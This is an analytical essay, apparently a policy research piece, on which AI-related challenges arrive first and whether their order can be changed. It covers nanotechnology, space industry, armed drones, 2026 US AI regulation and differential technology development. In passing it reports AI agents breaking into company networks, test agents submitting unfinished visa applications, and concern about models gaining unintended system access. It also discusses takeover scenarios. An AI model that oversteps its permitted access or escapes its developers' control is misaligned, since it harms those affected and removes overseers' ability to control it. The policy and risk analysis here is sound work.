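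Neither side could settle the matter by argument. Ribosomes show that some molecular manufacturing is possible, but they make only one family of products. A panel of the American National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate Drexler's machines would be. Accuracy matters because a machine that misplaced one atom in a million would make a thousand mistakes in a part with a billion atoms.

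The most promising route to nanotechnology may start with biology. A protein folds itself into a precise shape, so a designer can choose the right sequence of amino acids instead of placing each atom. AI has made protein design much easier, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that many synthetic biologists see a way to engineer all the machinery around the ribosome. Successive versions could look less like natural life and work with a wider range of materials.

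MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in the technology explosion, and Davidson and MacAskill put it after robots that can reproduce themselves. The main reason is probably that building it takes many steps. Researchers would use proteins to build slightly tougher tools, use those to build better ones, and test every generation in a laboratory. AI could suggest many designs for the next tool, but it couldn't test them until the machine needed for the tests existed.

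Nanotechnology is the least certain of the late placements. Building the first molecular machine would mainly require knowledge. The machine would weigh almost nothing, so it wouldn't need a huge factory or a fleet of robots. If AI learned to simulate chemical reactions accurately, researchers could skip many of the experiments, and nanotechnology might arrive before mass robotics.

Once self-replicating nanotechnology existed, it might not have to wait for ordinary factories. If a machine weighed a billionth of a gram and its numbers doubled every day, the copies could together weigh a tonne in about 50 days, given enough raw material and energy. No artificial machine can do this, and Smalley would have said that none ever will. But if one could, very little time would pass between its invention and its use at scale.

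Dangerous products could also come before the general technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones and which human immune systems might not be able to fight. Scientists warned about them in 2024. Making them would require major advances in biology, but not a machine that could print any material.

### Industry in space

Large-scale industry in space requires cheaper launches, robots that can work without people nearby, and a way to use materials already there. Launch costs have improved the most. The Space Shuttle carried cargo for tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram, while SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 reduced this to roughly $3,000.

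Cheap rockets alone wouldn't be enough for large-scale industry in space. At $3,000 per kilogram, launching a 10,000-tonne power station would cost $30 billion. If robots could make 95% of it from material on the Moon, the launch cost would fall to $1.5 billion, leaving aside the extra cost of reaching the Moon. In 1980, a NASA study proposed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would use lunar soil to build copies of itself. This loop of machines building more machines is likely to work first on Earth, where people can fix breakdowns.

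There would also be little reason to move heavy industry into space until industry on Earth had grown enormously, because people currently use energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Far more solar energy is available in space, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

Heat could eventually force industry to move into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion power stations produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, they would warm the planet by about 25°C. Energy use would have to double about 12 times to reach that level, which would take around 30 years if it doubled every two and a half years, or 12 years if it doubled every year. Solar power adds much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Companies might well go to space earlier for profit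 or military advantage.

Settlement of other stars could follow surprisingly soon after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first missions wouldn't need to carry people. A probe would need only information and enough machinery to start building with whatever it found, much as an acorn weighing about one gram can grow into an oak. They see no obvious reason why the probe would have to weigh more than about ten grams.

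The difficult part of sending probes to other galaxies is supplying the energy. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the world uses in about eight hours. Ten billion probes, roughly one for every galaxy within reach, would take about nine million years of the world's current energy use. But the Sun gives off that much in less than a minute, so a civilisation with large solar collectors in space could have enough energy to launch the probes almost as soon as the collectors were built.

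This calculation covers only the minimum energy. Engineers would still need a way to accelerate the probes, protect them from dust at enormous speed, slow them down at the other end and make them work after a long journey. The nearest stars are a few light years away, so even a perfect probe would take years to report back, and "soon after" might still mean decades.

### Rules that come before the rockets

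Decisions about space can come long before the industry does. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as their territory. It dates from a time when only a few governments could reach space, and it leaves unclear whether a company may own what it mines there. The United States passed a law in 2015 that allows its citizens to own such resources, and Luxembourg followed in 2017, though neither country had a mine in space.

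The United Nations is working on the same question. In 2022, its committee on outer space gave a working group until 2027 to develop recommended principles for the use of space resources. The principles wouldn't be binding, but governments often use such texts as a starting point for laws and treaties.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected more ambitious agreements by around 2027, possibly including a major new treaty. Their forecast rests mostly on private correspondence with senior international officials, so it is hard to check. Rival space powers usually take years to negotiate a new treaty, so principles on mining seem more likely than a comprehensive agreement.

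Even modest rules could matter a lot if they last as long as the old ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare expansion into space to the expansion of Russia, which grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia still draws much of its power from that land. A country that claimed most of the useful material in the Solar System could gain a similar advantage without fighting anyone.

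One proposal is for rules that would take effect only under certain conditions, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. A government might accept such a limit today because it doesn't restrict anyone yet and nobody knows who will be ahead when it does. In ten years, the leading country might refuse. If a challenge arrives when it forces a decision, space governance could arrive before mass robotics, even though space industry comes after it.

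### Why small armed drones came early

Small armed drones seem to be an exception, because they are physical weapons that armies already use in huge numbers. By its own count, Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024. Many cost a few hundred dollars, and drones cause a large share of the casualties in the war with Russia.

The drones spread quickly because they needed no new science. The motors, batteries, cameras and radio links came from industries that already made them for hobbyists and phone makers. A small workshop could assemble the parts, send the drones to the front and hear within days what had gone wrong. The buyers were also at war, so they didn't wait for a perfect design.

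MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about more extreme drones. They calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a beetle-sized armed drone for every person on Earth. Researchers have built flying machines about as small as a bumblebee, but nobody mass-produces autonomous weapons of that size, and the suppliers of ordinary drone parts can't simply switch to making them. In *AI 2027*, swarms of insect-sized drones appear only in 2029, after the robot factories.

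The rule that digital challenges come first has exceptions. A physical technology can arrive early if its parts are already in production, one small group can build and test it, and somebody badly wants it. It is likely to arrive late if it needs new materials, several generations of prototypes or factories that don't exist. By these criteria, armed drones belong with the early challenges, factory robots come later, and industry in space comes later still. Nanotechnology is hard to place because it needs many prototypes but perhaps not many factories.

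AI can also very quickly change physical weapons that armies already own. Most small drones still need a human pilot, which limits how many an army can fly at once. Better software could remove that limit for drones with suitable cameras and computers, without new factories. The same kind of update could make every humanoid robot more skilful overnight, but there would still be only tens of thousands of them at the end of 2026.

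## How do early challenges change the ability to meet later ones?

Hacking, persuasion and job losses matter partly because they affect the people who must deal with later challenges. A government that has coped with one AI crisis may have experienced staff, working laws and public trust when the next one starts. It may also be more secretive, or led by someone who won't give up power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that societies that succeed at one challenge will tend to succeed at others. For example, a society that uses AI to reason better is less likely to mishandle other problems through ignorance.

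### Shocks, tools and wealth

An early shock can help people meet later challenges if it frightens them into acting and leaves them able to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. An attack that shuts down hospitals for a week could convince them. The government might then hire AI experts, make companies report accidents and give a minister the power to stop a release.

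Only some of these preparations would help with other dangers. An office that collects reports of AI agents breaking into computers can also take reports of models helping people grow viruses. But a team that tests models for hacking skill can't test them properly for biology until it has biologists and a laboratory.

Useful AI tools could also arrive in time for later challenges. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to "community notes" on the social network X, which add context to misleading posts. These seem to work better than earlier fact-checking, partly because readers see the missing context instead of a simple warning. AI could write such notes within seconds and discuss them with doubtful readers for as long as they wanted.

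AI might also make new agreements possible. All major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but they can't easily check that nobody is making them. An AI monitoring system might confirm that a laboratory makes no weapons while keeping its commercial secrets private. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers what leaders might agree to if they had perfect lie detectors. He also notes that officials could get around the test by lying to their own president about the real plan, then sending him to take it.

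Wealth can also make societies safer. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more democratic. They spend more on safety because an extra £100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, while staying alive matters at least as much.

American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use a "relative risk aversion" of 1.4, which means that doubling someone's income divides the value of an extra pound to her by 2^1.4, or about 2.6. She should then be willing to pay at least 2.6 times as much for the same reduction in her risk of dying. Since her income has only doubled, she would spend a larger share of it on safety.

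The added wealth helps only if it arrives before the danger. It might in Forethought's turbocharged economy scenario, but in a silent intelligence explosion, people would face superintelligence with roughly the incomes they have now.

### Lasting damage

An early surge in economic growth could leave society richer and more experienced with AI, but Forethought warns that it could also lead to a growing class of unemployed people, opaque decisions by small elites, and wars over new technologies.

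A successful power grab could last because the winner would control later AI, but less dramatic changes in leadership could also matter for years. Political terms usually last several years, and replacing a chief executive can take months. If an intelligence explosion takes a year, the people in charge at the start will probably make most of the important decisions.

Damage to public reasoning would make later problems harder to notice. False beliefs can survive for centuries. In early modern Europe, belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that practical needs have limited false beliefs. For example, a farmer with badly mistaken ideas about crops goes hungry. If AI and robots provided everyone with food, people could hold mistaken ideas with much less harm to themselves, so those ideas might last longer.

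Fear of a rival could also bring AI under military secrecy. Alexander expects that once AI becomes very good at hacking, governments will treat AI companies somewhat like uranium miners. He compares the race for superintelligence to the early nuclear age, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted America to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb. A country that expected to reach superintelligence three months after its rival might consider attacking the rival's data centres. Secrecy would probably add to the danger, since neither side would know how far along the other was.

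Secrecy also leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. Alexander thinks that in a very fast explosion, safety would depend on a handful of people inside a company. He estimates that if the company had to publish its case that its AI was safe, the number of people examining its plans would rise from tens to hundreds. A military project would be much less likely to publish anything.

Some chances for agreement disappear once people know who is winning. Suppose that America and China each have a 50% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and that the winner would take everything. Before they know who will win, they could agree that the winner will give the loser 20% of the world's resources. Each side still expects 50% on average, but neither risks ending up with nothing, so both should prefer the deal.

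Now suppose that America's chance of winning rises to 95%. It then expects 95% of the resources without the deal but only 77% with it. Some American leaders might still accept the smaller share to avoid a 5% chance of losing everything, but many wouldn't. Once America has won, it has no selfish reason to sign. Even an early deal works only if each side can trust the other to keep it, so better ways to verify agreements would be very valuable.

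AI researchers could lose influence in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Such a refusal could be a serious threat while companies need them, but a strike would achieve very little after AI has automated their work.

### Which problems can wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that preparing only for AI takeover is not enough if another challenge arrives, or a good chance to prepare for it disappears, before there is AI that can help. They accept that it is sometimes enough, because people won't be able to deal with the other challenges if superintelligence takes over, and can ask it to solve them if it doesn't.

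They apply this test to most of their grand challenges, though they say only that each one "could" belong where they put it.

| Challenge | May arrive before AI can help | A chance to prepare may disappear early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes | |
| Highly destructive technologies | Yes | |
| Damage to public reasoning | Yes | |
| Concentration of power | Yes | Yes |
| Competitive pressures | | Yes |
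| Value lock-in | | Yes |
| Digital minds | | Yes |
| Space governance | | Yes |
| Nanotechnology, preference-shaping | | |

Concentration of power meets both conditions, so it is a good candidate for early work. Almost everyone in America might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on that power.

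The test depends on what counts as AI that can help. Even a brilliant AI adviser can't help a minister who isn't allowed to install it or won't listen to it. Governments could already get better advice from impartial experts, but leaders often choose advisers for their loyalty or because they know them personally. They may treat AI the same way and follow only the advice they like. If so, a challenge could arrive after AI is able to help but before anyone uses it.

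The test also works better as a discount than as a strict rule. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do so much research on space law that today's work makes no difference, and that otherwise it won't do any in time. Today's work is then worth about half as much as it would be if AI were never going to help. If the chance of AI help is 90%, today's work is worth about a tenth as much. Some problems are more than ten times as important as others, so a few late challenges may still deserve attention now.

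### Did hacking prepare governments for biological weapons?

Alexander predicted that AI would first frighten people with hacking, and that governments would then have to face difficult questions about AI security. As a result, he thought, "some sort of regulatory framework" might exist by the time AI mastered the production of biological weapons. Events in 2026 are an early test of this prediction, since AI has completed simulated attacks on company networks but has not been shown to provide comparable help in a biology laboratory.

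AI companies reacted first. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and by 2 June had announced an expansion to about 200. OpenAI later restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities. These limits applied to hacking, and the companies could lift them at any time.

President Trump signed an executive order on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to new models, particularly Mythos. The order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them, though developers can decline. Agencies use a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order also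 requires federal agencies to strengthen their own security.

The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licences for AI models. The order sets the period of access at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days may be enough to find and repair some security flaws, but a review that can't delay a release provides little protection if it finds a serious problem on the last day.

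*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the details of the tests by early August, a few weeks after AI agents broke into companies. The government's approach broadened in late September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor areas including hacking and biological and chemical threats. They also promised to keep models from gaining unintended access to computer systems, which is one form of loss of control.

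The accord is voluntary, but the companies have since set some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Regular meetings to set standards could create legal problems, because plaintiffs have already accused AI companies of breaking competition law by coordinating to slow development.

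Compulsory rules may follow. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to recommend how to oversee AI, with a report due around the start of February. Its leader, Jay Clayton, said the group was considering mandatory reports of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

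After a summit in September, America and China also announced a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expects the two countries to share methods for testing models and keeping people in control of them (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The reporting channel could help during an epidemic or an attack by runaway agents, but it doesn't oblige any company to make its models safer.

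State laws do bind companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the break-ins by AI agents helped prompt a wave of state laws on safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. California has created a process for approving AI auditors, but it had already passed a broader law, SB 53, in September 2025. That law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons and AI that escapes its developer's control.

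The European Union acted even earlier. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows the European Commission to fine them from August 2026. The accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, covers biological weapons and loss of control. So at least two sets of binding rules that cover biology came before the cyber events of 2026, and those events can't have caused them.

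| Measure | Does it bind AI companies? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted releases, from April 2026 | No | Hacking |
| Executive order, June 2026 | No | Hacking |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | No | AI risks and incidents in general |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended access to computers |
| New state laws, 2026 | Yes | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
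| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Catastrophic risks, including biology and loss of control |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Serious risks, including biology and loss of control |

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, but by December its members had proposed several. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) highlights three: SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE would also place government testers inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Such limits could prevent a company from fully automating its research, so the bill addresses loss of control much more directly than the June order.

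If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of its rules would take effect 18 months later, in December 2028. Open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by only four to seven months, so dangerous abilities could become widely available long before then. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, which would help if officials noticed the danger in time.

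A stricter proposal would pause advanced AI development until a new government department had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that members of both houses introduced versions of the proposal in September.

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong bill is unlikely to get that much Republican support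 at today's level of concern. He sees better chances for narrower measures, such as incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

The first half of Alexander's prediction held up well. Within two months of Mythos, an administration that opposed AI regulation began to examine new models because of hacking. The second half held up only partly. America now has a framework that covers biology, but a company can ignore the White House Accord without breaking federal law.

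Alexander also expected AI hacking to hurt the case for a pause, because nobody would want China's automated hackers to get ahead. Trump did say in September that he was reluctant to add new rules because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But the public seems to have moved the other way. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development.

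One case can't show how much of this would have happened without the cyber attacks. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, but some may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs. A spy scandal at Nvidia gave the push for stricter limits on chip exports much of its strength. AI companies had begun in 2025 to take precautions against biological misuse, so the accord's section on biology may largely repeat what they were already doing.

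The attacks of 2026 were also fairly mild. A disaster that killed thousands of people might lead to much stronger laws, or to emergency powers that a president never gives back. And since nobody has publicly shown that AI has mastered biological weapons, the new rules haven't been tested against the danger Alexander hoped they would be in place for.

### Who gets the helpful tools first?

Forecasting is one of the few helpful tools whose progress is easy to measure. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, expert forecasters still outperformed the best language models on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of human participants. AI could therefore already compete with good forecasters, though luck affects the result of any single tournament.

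MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a way to train AI models to forecast better. A developer could feed a model information in chronological order and have it predict each year before it sees what happened. After studying everything up to 2015, for example, the model would make forecasts for 2016. This would give it far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime, though they accept that the method might be difficult or ineffective.

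An AI that forecasts ordinary events well may not forecast rare disasters well. If it gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, about three should happen. If nine happen, it is probably underestimating the risk. But there haven't been enough engineered pandemics to test its forecasts of them this way, so a government would have to decide whether to trust those forecasts based on the AI's record on questions like elections and exchange rates.

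Governments might also get the best tools first and use them to stay in power. A system that helps a health ministry predict epidemics might also help a president predict which officers are likely to desert her, or which protests are about to grow. If her office alone had access to the system, the public might never find out she was using it this way. Better forecasting could then help a government do its job while making it harder for people to remove that government.

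The June order makes this worry more concrete by giving the government early access to the strongest models and a role in choosing which organisations get them next. According to Mondaq, the order sets no criteria for that choice. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns that officials could use this role against companies they dislike. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has sued to overturn the decision.

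For now, AI companies get the best tools before any government does, because they use their models internally for months before release. Wiblin considers it possible that China's government is stealing the parameters of American models, which would give it fuller access than the American government has. Keeping these tools away from officials could therefore leave a government unable to understand what a company or a foreign rival was doing, and the danger of a power grab would remain.

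A better protection is to give courts, opposition parties and journalists good tools too. They may not need the best ones, since checking a plan is often easier than devising it. An opposition party with a slightly weaker AI could still search a 2,000-page bill for clauses that remove limits on the president. Checking works much less well against secret plans, or against a series of small changes that each look harmless.

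## Can the order be changed, and should it be?

One way to change the order is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that courts and health ministries can use the protective ones before the dangerous ones arrive. Researchers call this differential technology development.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), proposed the idea partly because he expected bans to fail. He thought somebody would probably develop any technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since one illegal factory does limited damage. But one violation could be fatal if the product is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom concluded that people have more influence over when technologies arrive than over whether they do.

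Some evidence suggests that timing is flexible. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of Bostrom's later work, covers inventions that could have come much earlier. Wheeled luggage appeared only in the 1970s. People apparently flew paper lanterns on hot air before the year 200, but nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. If 1,500 years can pass before someone tries an idea on a larger scale, money and attention can probably bring some technologies forward.

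These examples don't show that anyone can hold a technology back. But commercial potential, which Bostrom saw as the main obstacle to bans, partly depends on laws and public opinion, as it did for nuclear power.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) develops the idea further by distinguishing technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that offer the same benefit with less risk. For example, a filter that stops an AI model from helping with weapons makes the model safer, and a respirator protects people if the filter fails.

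### Superintelligence before nanotechnology?

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because a superintelligence could help protect people from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both dangers without help.

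Superintelligence could also shorten the most dangerous period, between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Bostrom allowed that it might still be better to develop nanotechnology first if copying human brains into computers turned out to be the safest route to superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make that copying much easier.

The argument combines two kinds of risk, which Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk grows with the time people spend in a situation. For example, the longer we go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit us. A step risk comes from going through a change, and generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes. Delay therefore adds to state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

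Suppose, using invented numbers, that creating superintelligence carries a one-off 30% risk of catastrophe and, if it goes well, removes the danger from nanotechnology. Until then, nanotechnology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 70%.

If nanotechnology comes first and superintelligence follows 20 years later, the chance of surviving those 20 years at a 1% annual risk is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If superintelligence still carries a one-off risk of 30%, the chance of surviving both is only 57%. People could use the 20 years to make superintelligence safer, but they would have to cut its risk to below about 14% to raise the overall chance of survival above 70%.

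More generally, waiting is better if

(1 − s)^T · (1 − q) > 1 − p

where s is the yearly risk during the wait, T is the number of years, p is the one-off risk without the wait, and q is the one-off risk after it. With p at 30% and T at 20 years, the answer depends heavily on s.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Chance of surviving 20 years | One-off risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 28.6% |
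| 0.5% | 90% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 14.4% |
| 2% | 67% | No reduction is enough |

At 0.1% a year, a small improvement in safety is enough to justify the wait for superintelligence, but at 2% even perfect safety would not justify it.

The example also assumes that superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology, but a government that controlled the superintelligence could use nanotechnology to attack its rivals.

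The most questionable assumption is that people who wait for superintelligence have to live with nanotechnology in the meantime. Nanotechnology will probably come late, so the world could wait for years with neither. The yearly risk would then come from other sources, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and might be much lower than 1%.

The same reasoning can support opposite policies. In 2003, Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed "with great care, as soon as possible". According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of the 2014 book, he later judged the risks of the current situation to be low compared with the step risk from AI (the risk of the transition itself). This was a big reason he came to see rapid progress in computer hardware as broadly undesirable.

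The guide also gives reasons to hurry. People alive today may die before advanced technology can save them, so anyone who cares mainly about them has a reason to want it sooner. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements the guide summarises, raises the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that would explain why we see no alien civilisations. If the obstacle is ahead of us and isn't AI, our yearly risk could be much higher than it looks. But the obstacle might just as well be behind us, for example if life almost never begins.

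Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed slowing research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, when the world might be ready for it. If the yearly risk during a 14-year wait were 0.1%, the delay would be worth it even if it only cut the one-off risk from 30% to 29%. If the yearly risk were 1%, the delay would have to cut the one-off risk to about 19%. In both cases, the delay is worth it only if it works and people use the time well.

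### Getting the helpful tools sooner

Researchers at Forethought think the order of AI's effects might be "pretty malleable". They would like AI tools for reasoning and coordination to come early, because these could help people handle what follows. Funders could invest in these tools, and governments could help people adopt them. The researchers also consider a silent intelligence explosion unusually dangerous, so they suggest speeding up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence.

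They also argue that people today should mostly concentrate on the earliest changes, which nobody else will be able to shape.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests ways to get helpful AI sooner, such as collecting specialised data, writing well-defined questions, and building the software that models need for particular jobs. Suppose a system for monitoring a weapons treaty needs a model that arrives in January 2029, plus a year of collecting satellite images and testing. If people collect the images beforehand, the system might be ready by April 2029 instead of January 2030, and nine months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

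A tool for reasoning can also mislead its users. If half the members of a parliament relied on an AI assistant that subtly favoured its developer, getting it a year earlier would make things worse. Forethought therefore wants ways to measure how trustworthy these tools are before encouraging people to adopt them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a broader programme called "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He favours technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power over them, such as clean indoor air, secure software and community notes.

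Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario makes the leading AI vastly more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In one of the scenario's endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin argues that a world with such advanced technology should also have much better medicine and protection against disease.

This is a good criticism of the scenario, but even if a superintelligence designed an excellent air filter in an afternoon, a country would still need factories and electricians to put one in every classroom. Buterin's argument therefore gives a stronger reason to start building defences than to expect them in time.

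*Preparing for launch*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers. One likely reason is that many of the people who benefit from these technologies don't pay for them. If a restaurant cleans its air and stops an outbreak, it also protects people who have never eaten there.

Chan and colleagues list several ways for governments to support useful work that the market neglects, including prizes, tax incentives, access to computing power and promises to buy a product once it exists. A promise to buy 50 million good respirators, for example, could persuade a manufacturer to build a factory before an epidemic.

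### Making dangerous abilities wait

A government can also change the order by delaying a dangerous ability until its safeguards are ready. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might have to meet certain conditions, such as having reliable monitoring, before they continue to develop or use their models. Another option is to limit how much a model's abilities can grow within a given period. Countries could also agree to forgo some abilities entirely.

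Such conditions have an advantage over a fixed delay, because nobody has to predict how long the safeguards will take. If a model that can help people make viruses can't be released until its filters withstand outside testing, the filters come first whether they take three months or three years. But a company that loses money every week it waits has a strong reason to declare its filters good enough, so somebody else should judge them. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to hold models back, for instance by slowing down every company except its favourite.

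MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar delay for a much later challenge. Countries could agree to ban sending probes to settle other star systems, either for a while or unless there is widespread approval. People could then use superintelligence to think carefully about who should own the stars before anyone claims them.

The first claims might be impossible to undo. A probe that travels at almost the speed of light is very hard to catch, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that settled star systems would be easier to defend than to attack. A defender could, for example, surround its system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at that speed.

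The loss from waiting looks small by comparison. Even at 99% of the speed of light, probes would take up to about 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range, so a decade of discussion would add almost nothing to the total time. Enforcing the agreement would be harder, since a single successful launch could defeat its purpose.

### A head start for defenders

Companies can also choose who gets access to an existing technology first. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a larger group from June, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before most attackers had anything comparable.

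If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by four to seven months, AISI's usual estimate, they would have caught up between August and November. The first organisations would then have had at least four months to prepare, and those that joined in June at least two. The head start may have been longer if open-weight models were slow to match the sudden jump in April, or shorter if attackers got similar abilities sooner from another company's model or a stolen one.

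We know little about how well this worked. Defenders have reported progress in finding flaws, but there seems to be no public estimate of how many attacks the early access prevented.

The attacks in Britain since September don't settle the question either, because they exploited old weaknesses. The absence of more advanced attacks could mean that defenders fixed the new flaws in time, or just that attackers didn't need to use them.

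A fairer test of early access would compare similar programs whose makers got access at different times, and count how many flaws attackers exploited in each. Comparing organisations with and without early access wouldn't give a clear answer, because a company that qualifies probably has better security to begin with.

Staged access is still a sensible precaution, since society loses little by waiting a few months for a better hacking model. It works best for companies that make widely used software, because one repair can protect millions of customers. It is much less useful in biology, where defenders may need years to install equipment.

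### How the plan could backfire

Many advances help both attackers and defenders. Bostrom considered such advances neutral for security, unless a responsible country made them and so increased its lead over potential enemies. That exception is risky, because nearly every government considers itself responsible. It is safer to favour technologies of little use in an attack, such as respirators and air filters.

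Even a purely defensive technology can be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with perfect missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. If a rival saw this coming, it might attack before the defence was ready.

Surveillance is another difficult case, because whether a technology counts as protective depends on which danger one fears most. In 2002, Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible", because it could make necessary rules easier to enforce. It might help the police find a terrorist's laboratory, but it could also help keep an authoritarian regime in power.

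Rivals may ignore the plan, which matters much less for defences than for delays. A country with clean air in its schools is safer even if no other country does the same. But if three companies hold back a dangerous model and a fourth publishes one just as capable, the delay is over. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to check compliance with an agreement before they need one.

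Bostrom had a more drastic answer for a country that refused controls on dangerous nanotechnology. He thought others should try persuasion and pressure, but be ready to use force as a last resort. Using force would be extremely dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons. The threat of force might also encourage governments to hide their research, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

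Some people doubt that anyone can predict the effects of technology well enough to choose a better order. The LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's work cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as someone who distrusts detailed, abstract arguments about the far future. The nanotechnology example supports this doubt, because changing the assumed yearly risk from 0.1% to 2% reverses the conclusion, and nobody knows the true figure.

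Uncertainty matters less for measures that are useful in many possible futures. Better ventilation would reduce ordinary flu even if nobody ever made a biological weapon. A plan to develop superintelligence sooner because it might protect us from nanotechnology has no similar benefit if the reasoning is wrong, and the mistake could be fatal.

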